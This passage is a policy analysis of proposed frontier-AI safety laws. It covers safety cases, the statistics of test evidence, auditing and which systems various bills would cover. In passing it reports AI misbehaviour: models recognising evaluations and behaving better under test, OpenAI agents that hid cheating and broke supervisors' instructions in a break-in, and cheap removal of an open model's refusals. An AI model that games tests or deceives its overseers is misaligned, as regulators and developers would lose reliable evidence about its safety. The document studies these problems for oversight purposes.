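That is one every 50 years, which is within the claim. If a jailbreak let half of the attackers through, the rate would rise to 0.5 a year, ten times the limit. A jailbreak fixed within a week would bring the year's total to only about 0.03, but one that lasted two months would bring it to 0.1, twice the limit. The risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company notices a jailbreak, which a single risk score wouldn't have shown, so the regulator reviewing this case should spend more time on that and less on the uplift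 trial.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also hear a "risk case", in which someone else argues that the model is dangerous, roughly as in a trial. The 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft shows why that would help. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards unresolved and missed the one that probably caused the fire.

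### Who owes the demonstration, and about what

A legislature that requires a safety case still has to define which harms the case must cover. The example above covers only one harm, and a chatbot shown to be safe in that respect could still be able to break into other companies' servers. If a statute required a model to be "safe" without naming the harms, the developer would have to address everything from pathogens to bad medical advice, and a regulator could always find something missing.

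The statute also needs a trigger, as a harm clause does. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), introduced in September 2025, would require government testing before sale for any system that crosses its compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's recent models below 10^26 operations would not have to be tested, however good the tests were. The bill also sets no pass mark, so a developer would meet the requirement by having its system tested, whatever the result.

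The evidence a developer has to provide depends on which harms the requirement covers. Most of the evidence about biological weapons concerns the model and its safeguards. If the harm is a seizure of power by the company's own executives, the model's test scores would hardly matter, and most of the evidence would concern who has access to the strongest model.

### From reasonable care to government approval

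California's vetoed SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard from ordinary negligence law. Earlier versions required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, from August 2024, instead required "reasonable care" to prevent such a risk and barred release if one remained.

Reasonable care is mostly a test of how the developer behaved. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Model A from the earlier comparison of harm clauses has a 1% chance each year of contributing to 1,000 deaths. At $13.7 million per death, the expected loss is $137 million a year, so a precaution that halves the risk is worth about $68 million a year. Under Hand's test, a developer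 would have to take the precaution if it cost $20 million a year, which would leave half the risk, but could decline it at $100 million, which would leave all of it.

SB 1047 also left much of the burden with the state. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year, but they wouldn't have needed anyone's approval to release a model. To stop a release or win damages, California's Attorney General would have had to sue and prove a violation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, introduced a successor the next year, SB 53, that emphasised transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

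Under the U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of 2 June 2026, a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard sounds stricter, but it allows a more useful model to carry more risk, and the draft doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the benefits. A developer would count everything its model does for medicine and business, even though customers might get nearly all of that from a safer competing model.

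This standard is also for auditors, and does not itself bar a release. Large developers would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess them twice a year and send the results to CAISI, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Bullock points out that CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but the company might not have to act on a bad audit. Congress should amend the text to require companies to respond.

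*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals from the end of 2026 that go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The leaked Anthropic draft, by contrast, would have made the department prove its case to a judge. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

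Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and could not release it if no decision was made. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised a proposal to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

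Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, according to her office. Such requirements can make a framework more thorough, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable. Without a number or a comparison from the government, an auditor has to use the company's own limit or make one up.

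Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft in early December. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Maloy says in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use.

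| Text | Standard | Who judges | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (final text of August 2024; vetoed) | Reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, if the state sues | Penalties, damages or an order to stop |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, 2 June 2026) | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Private auditors with a federal licence | Unclear |
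| Revised FRONTIER Act (proposal, November 2026) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (bill, introduced 3 December 2026) | Government approval | The regulator, relying on independent organisations | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, December 2026) | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can block the model |

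The SAFE AI draft would also let CAISI limit the pace of development. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models, which might mean compute. It could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed. Such limits are useful when developers don't yet know enough about the next model to write its safety case, but CAISI would still need a way to measure capability.

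Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow about 32-fold in that time. Congress could shorten the wait by requiring companies to submit their existing test results at once and adding the government's own tests later.

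### How Washington reviews models now

Without any of these laws, the US government has already stopped a model's release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary programme, headed by the National Security Agency, to evaluate what frontier models can do in a cyberattack. Companies would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

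On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that Anthropic had to withdraw the model altogether because a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot. The Lawfare analysis reports that the order forced two models off the market and both returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

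Bullock declines to judge whether the decision was wise, since that depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He objects that the government was caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI, and gave Anthropic no due process. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. The burden was therefore on Anthropic to get its model back, with no published standard to meet and no ordinary way to appeal.

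Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI ("superintelligence") Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. No federal statute requires such audits or defines what they must cover. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that had never tested a frontier model. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law, which would at least give companies a legal basis for challenging a refusal in court.

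### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time. To show a rate below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

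Making trials resemble real use and recognising failures when they happen are bigger obstacles than computing power. At 10,000 tokens per trial and $10 per million tokens, three million trials cost $300,000. Attackers also don't behave like a random sample, since they keep changing the prompt until one works and then share it. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular product, because a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day.

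Combining safeguards can let a developer support a stronger safety claim with fewer trials. If 3,000 trials without a failure show that a filter fails less than once in 1,000 attacks, and another 3,000 show the same for a separate monitor, both should fail together less than once in a million. Showing this takes 6,000 trials instead of three million. But the calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, and a prompt that fools one AI system often fools another. If the monitor misses half of the attacks that the filter misses, the combined rate could be one in 2,000. A safety case should therefore include a direct test of how often the safeguards fail together.

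Tests provide weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 300,000 of the three million trials then provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper limit on its failure rate there rises to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials can set such a limit.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for the human baseline. Later models are far more capable. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July 2026 incident, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating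 alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The result doesn't show whether those models had become safer or had noticed the test, and a company would naturally prefer the first explanation.

Evaluators can reduce the chance that a model behaves differently in tests. They can build tests from records of real use, or monitor the model after release and compare its behaviour with its test results. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, and try to suppress them. However, nobody can yet reliably estimate the remaining chance that the model behaves differently in tests.

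### METR's review of a real safety argument

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

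Whether Anthropic would pass a legal test on this evidence depends on the standard of proof. METR's best guess would support the company if the law required it to show that its models were more likely than not to be safe, but Anthropic would fail if it had to rule out serious misalignment with high confidence. The conclusion also won't hold for long, because it depends on limits in capability that Anthropic and its competitors are working hard to remove. A law should therefore set an expiry date for each safety case and require a new case after a significant gain in capability.

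OpenAI now uses safety cases too. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI had earlier paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. Reviewing internal use improves on most of the laws, but OpenAI sets the standard, writes the case and decides whether to accept it. A letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also signed by Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Congress to have the government set the standards and to require independent audits.

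### How drugs, aircraft and reactors get approved

Drug regulators accept quite weak evidence about rare harms. A trial in which 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies from it shows only that the drug kills fewer than about one in 1,000. The FDA weighs that uncertainty against the benefits, much as the June draft would, then monitors the drug after approval and can withdraw it. This approach suits a hosted model, which its developer can also withdraw. But a model, unlike a drug, may behave better when it is being tested, and the harm from a single use could spread to millions of other people.

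Under American and European guidance, aircraft makers have to show that a catastrophic failure is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead test components, calculate how failures combine, and add backups. They can do this because they understand the components and have decades of accident records. An AI developer can do the same for the chips and power switches around a model, but can do much less of it for the model itself, since nobody can divide the model into parts with known failure rates.

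Nuclear regulation is a better source for the legal standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, which is less than certainty. US nuclear regulation has also long allowed approval in two stages. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court let a company start building a reactor near Detroit before it had resolved every safety question, because it would still need a separate licence to operate. The dissenters worried that regulators would find it hard to refuse that licence once the company had spent the money. An AI law could likewise require security and monitoring plans before training and test evidence before internal use, but it would raise the same worry about refusing a developer that had already spent $140 million on a training run.

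### What a demonstration would cost

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that a developer can't guarantee what other people will do with its model. None of the proposals requires a guarantee, and the chatbot example shows how a developer can estimate misuse and set a limit on it. The objection is stronger for misalignment. METR's review suggests that one of the best-equipped companies couldn't meet a demanding standard in 2026. Strictly applying such a standard would block the most capable models until the science improved. That may be the right policy, but Congress should choose it openly, before the first developer applies.

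Developers would find it harder to show that open-weight models are safe, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. In the chatbot example, the safeguards stopped 98% of attackers. Without them, the expected number of extra attacks rises from 0.02 a year to 1, which is 20 times the limit. The developer would have to show that the model itself gives attackers almost no help, for example by filtering its training data and then testing whether the missing knowledge can be restored. Alternatively, it could show that people can already download an equally capable model, so that releasing another adds little risk. A regulator should fix the date of that comparison, because otherwise each new model could pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last. Even with these options, a strict standard would probably end open releases at the frontier, which would hurt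 researchers who depend on them.

Large companies can also absorb the cost more easily. The laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million, which is about 1.4% of the price of a training run of 10^26 operations and 14% of one at 10^25. Revenue tiers can spare small firms this expense, but they miss a small firm with a dangerous model. It would be better for the government to pay for the expensive trials and share the results, since the same questions apply to several companies' models. Each developer would then pay only for evidence about its own safeguards.

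The regulator's capacity is the most practical difficulty. According to Bullock, the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Bullock argues that the federal government should start building expertise now because it can't do so in a few months. Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million to review a typical new application, and AI developers could pay similar fees.

Supporters of private auditors think the auditors would keep up with the technology better than an agency would. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, calls for a competitive market of verifiers. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says this market doesn't exist yet, so the government would have to do the work at first. The Institute for Security and Technology says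 that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

Bullock expects that if AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as under Illinois's law, the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Congress could have CAISI assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, whichever bill it takes up.

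## Five AI systems tested against each kind of rule

A duty such as demonstrating safety applies only to the systems a law covers, and current laws and bills differ widely in which systems they cover. The five hypothetical systems in this section show where they differ. These systems are unrelated to Models A and B in the comparison of harm clauses.

- A is a public general-purpose model. Its developer trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations and has $20 billion in annual revenue.
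- B is just as capable as A, but the same developer trained it with only 6 × 10^25 operations.
- C is a university's biological design model, trained with 2 × 10^24 operations.
- D is an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which a company with $5 million in revenue has since modified.
- E is as capable as A and took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, but its developer uses it only internally, for AI research.

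We assume that A is about as capable as the best public models at the end of 2026, that A, B and D are on sale or free to download in Europe, and that A's developer also built E.

| Test | Wording applied |
|---|---|
| Human comparison | AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks" (Sanders-Casar summary of 3 September 2026; a proposal) |
| 10^26 operations | A "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations (California's SB 53; enacted September 2025) |
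| EU line | A general-purpose model above 10^25 operations, on the EU market and outside the research exemption (AI Act, enacted, with the guidelines of July 2025) |
| Revenue | "annual gross revenues" above $500 million (SB 53, without its compute test) |
| Capability list | Capacity to "uplift" weapon design, deceive humans, automate AI research and so on (Sanders-Casar bill, introduced September 2026, as reported in the press) |
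| Harm clause alone | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, applied to any AI model |

In the results, "clear" means the rule's wording plainly covers the system, and "arguable" means a lawyer could make a respectable case either way. These labels are interpretations of the texts, not court rulings.

| System | Human comparison | 10^26 operations | EU line | Revenue | Capability list | Harm clause alone |
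|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Arguable |
| B | Arguable | Not covered | Clear | Clear | Clear | Arguable |
| C | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| D | Arguable | Not covered | Clear for the original developer; not covered for the modifier | Not covered for the modifier | Arguable | Arguable |
| E | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Arguable |

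A is the kind of system legislators had in mind, but even its results are uncertain in two places. Whether it matches humans depends on which humans and which tasks are used for the comparison. Under the harm clause, the state would argue that A could give expert-level help with a weapon, and the developer would reply that its safeguards make the risk too small to be "material".

The result under the capability list is clearer. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. A court could hardly find that such a model lacks the capacity to deceive humans. The developer's best defence would be that this capacity doesn't meet the bill's requirement that a precursor trait "could lead to" superintelligence, but that would be hard to argue about a model that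 also does AI research.

### System B and the missing operations

B can do everything A can, so any test based on ability has to treat them alike. The 10^26 threshold separates them because B used a fifth as much compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could build B about 11 months after A. After one more year, a model with the same ability would need 10^25 operations, so it would no longer exceed the EU's threshold either.

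The legal difference between A and B is large. If A causes a critical safety incident, its developer must report it within 15 days in California and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. For an incident involving B, the California Legislature wrote that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models, so a false statement about B's dangers would not violate the ban but might violate ordinary consumer law.

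SB 53 also counts the compute of an earlier model that the developer builds on, so the result for B could depend on how the developer built it. If the developer made B by shrinking A and training it further, A's 3 × 10^26 operations would probably count, and B would be a frontier model. If it trained B from scratch, they would not count. Different legal duties could therefore apply to two models with the same abilities, depending on whether training started from an earlier model.

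California could cover B by lowering its threshold. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would probably have prevented that, because it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The federal proposals from the end of the year would leave California free to act.

### System C and the scientists who use it

C is well below both compute thresholds, and it also fails both laws' requirement that a model be general-purpose. The definition based on human performance doesn't cover it either. C may be better than any biologist at predicting DNA sequences, but that is one field, and a prosecutor who counted each sequence as a separate "task" would probably lose.

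The revenue test may cover C by accident, because a large research university can take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. The only dispute would be over how much of that counts as revenue. But the test would then also cover the English department's essay-marking software, while a start-up could build an exact copy of C and have no duties.

Whether the two tests that address C's actual danger would cover it depends on their wording. President Biden's 2023 order listed help for "non-experts", which would probably exclude C because it mostly helps people who already have expertise. According to Roll Call, the Sanders-Casar bill lists a capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons, and C might well do that for a trained virologist. A prosecutor would also have to show that this capacity "could lead to" superintelligence, which makes little sense for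 a model that only works with DNA. If the court ignored that difficulty because the bill expressly names the capacity, the university could possess an illegal system. When he presented the bill, Casar spoke hopefully about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", which many biological design models are meant to produce.

The harm clause is the only test under which C's result depends on what the university does with the model. SB 53's definition refers to the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. If the university kept C on its own servers for 30 researchers it had vetted, it could argue that the risk was too small to be material. If it posted the weights online, that argument would be much weaker. The capability list would give the same result in both cases, because the model's abilities would be the same. The harm clause therefore fits C better, but it requires the university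 to estimate a risk that has been hard to measure in professional uplift trials.

### System D and its two developers

D's modifier is safely below the American threshold, even if it has to count every operation that the original developer used. It would then start at 8 × 10^25 operations and have to add 2 × 10^25 to reach the threshold, which would cost about $28 million at the chip prices used earlier, or more than five years of its revenue. To take on duties under the EU guidelines, it would have to use a third as much compute as the original developer did, which would cost about $37 million.

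The changes most likely to make D dangerous are much cheaper. In 2023, researchers removed the refusals from a large open model for under $200. Doing the same to D would not trigger any of the tests based on compute or revenue. The capability list might cover the modified version, but someone would have to test it, because the original developer's results would be out of date. The harm clause could apply to both the developer and the modifier, and the text doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between them.

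The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025 deals with the original developer more directly. The U.S. Senate text defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer" and expressly includes open-source releases. D is below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, but if Congress lowered it to 10^25, the original developer would have to join the government's testing programme before posting the weights. The modifier might also count as a developer. Congress Docket reports a fine of at least $1 million a day, which would use up the modifier's annual revenue in five days.

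### System E behind closed doors

E may be the most consequential of the five, because it helps build the next generation of models. It gets the same result as A under the human comparison and the capability list, since neither depends on where a model runs. According to its summary, the Sanders-Casar bill covers anyone who would "develop or deploy" a superintelligent system, so keeping E in-house would not exempt its developer.

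E falls outside California's law, and its status in the EU is arguable. SB 53's duties on internal use apply only to frontier models, and training E took only 6 × 10^25 operations. If it had taken twice as many, the law would cover E.

E's compute is six times the EU threshold, but EU law may not cover it because of the law's market and research limits. If E wrote much of the code for A, the European Commission could argue that E was essential to a product on sale and was therefore on the market itself. The developer would answer that E is a research tool. A law that combined California's internal-use duties with the EU's compute threshold would cover E without the need to settle that dispute.

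If the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's duties began at deployment, it would not cover E even with a lower threshold, because E never leaves its developer's custody. The final approval required by the Sanders-Casar bill would not apply to E either, since Roll Call describes it as coming before "public deployment" and E is never deployed publicly. That bill would instead cover E earlier, through the plans that companies must submit before development and through the pause, which Stan reports would apply from 10^25 operations.

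The revenue result depends on the assumption that A's developer owns E. An independent laboratory with no product would fall below a revenue threshold whatever it built. If E were its largest model, the laboratory would not be a frontier developer under SB 53.

### Compute or revenue first, then a harm clause

California's law already combines a compute trigger with a harm clause, and it covers only system A of the five. A broader version would apply to any developer that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or had more than $500 million in revenue. The developer would have to assess and manage the catastrophic risk from every AI model it built. For the wider trigger to have any effect, the drafter would need to replace "frontier model" with "AI model" throughout the harm clause.

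This design covers A, B and E, and a developer could check in advance whether it applied. It still misses D's modifier, C if a start-up or a small college builds it, and E if it belongs to a laboratory with no sales and no larger model. Even for a covered developer, the harm clause leaves out dangers that don't follow the routes to harm it lists, such as an obedient model that helps its owner rig an election.

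The harmless activity this rule burdens is mostly at large companies that have little to do with frontier AI. Thousands of American companies have more than $500 million in revenue, and many of them train a model of some kind. A supermarket chain that trains a model to forecast grocery demand would have to assess it for catastrophic risk. The assessment would be short, but the company would still need a lawyer to read the statute.

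A legislature could exempt the supermarket by limiting the duty to general-purpose models, but that would also exempt C. The law would then need a separate provision for models trained on biological data.

### A capability list, then a safety demonstration

The other design is based on what a model can do. If a model had a listed capability, its developer would have to show a regulator that the model was safe enough before using or releasing it. The Sanders-Casar bill contains both a list and an approval process, but it bans systems with a listed trait instead of sending them for review.

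Hernandez's LessWrong post, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, supports acting at this stage. It notes that product liability and export controls already apply to a risky "precursor" state, whether or not anyone intended harm or any harm occurred. Requiring a safety demonstration also acts at this stage, without making the dangerous capability itself a crime. Strict liability would be harder on D's modifier, which might not know what its changes had added.

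A, B and E would all need a demonstration, because they have the same abilities. C or D would need one if testers found that it gave serious help with weapon design. But E's developer would never have to produce a demonstration if it were due only before public release, as approval is in the Sanders-Casar bill.

The design still misses any danger that isn't on the list and any model that hides its abilities during testing. Like any capability test, it also comes too late to prevent the training run. D poses a further problem, because a demonstration for the original version gives little evidence of what someone who modifies it later might add.

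The burden is heaviest for small developers. At the chip prices used earlier, training A would cost about $420 million and training C about $2.8 million. A laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran, at $1.9 million, would add less than half a percent to the cost of A but about two thirds to the cost of C. It would cost D's modifier 38% of its annual revenue.

Many of the developers paying for demonstrations would also have harmless models. Suppose that small developers submit 1,000 models a year to a quick screening test, and that 20 of them are dangerous. If the test catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

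Dangerous models flagged: 20 × 0.95 = 19

Harmless models flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49

About 72% of the developers who had to produce a demonstration would have nothing dangerous to report, and one dangerous model would still get through. The numbers are invented, but any screening test for a rare trait has this problem. If each of the 49 harmless models needed a trial at the same price, their developers would spend about $93 million in total, much of it from university research budgets.
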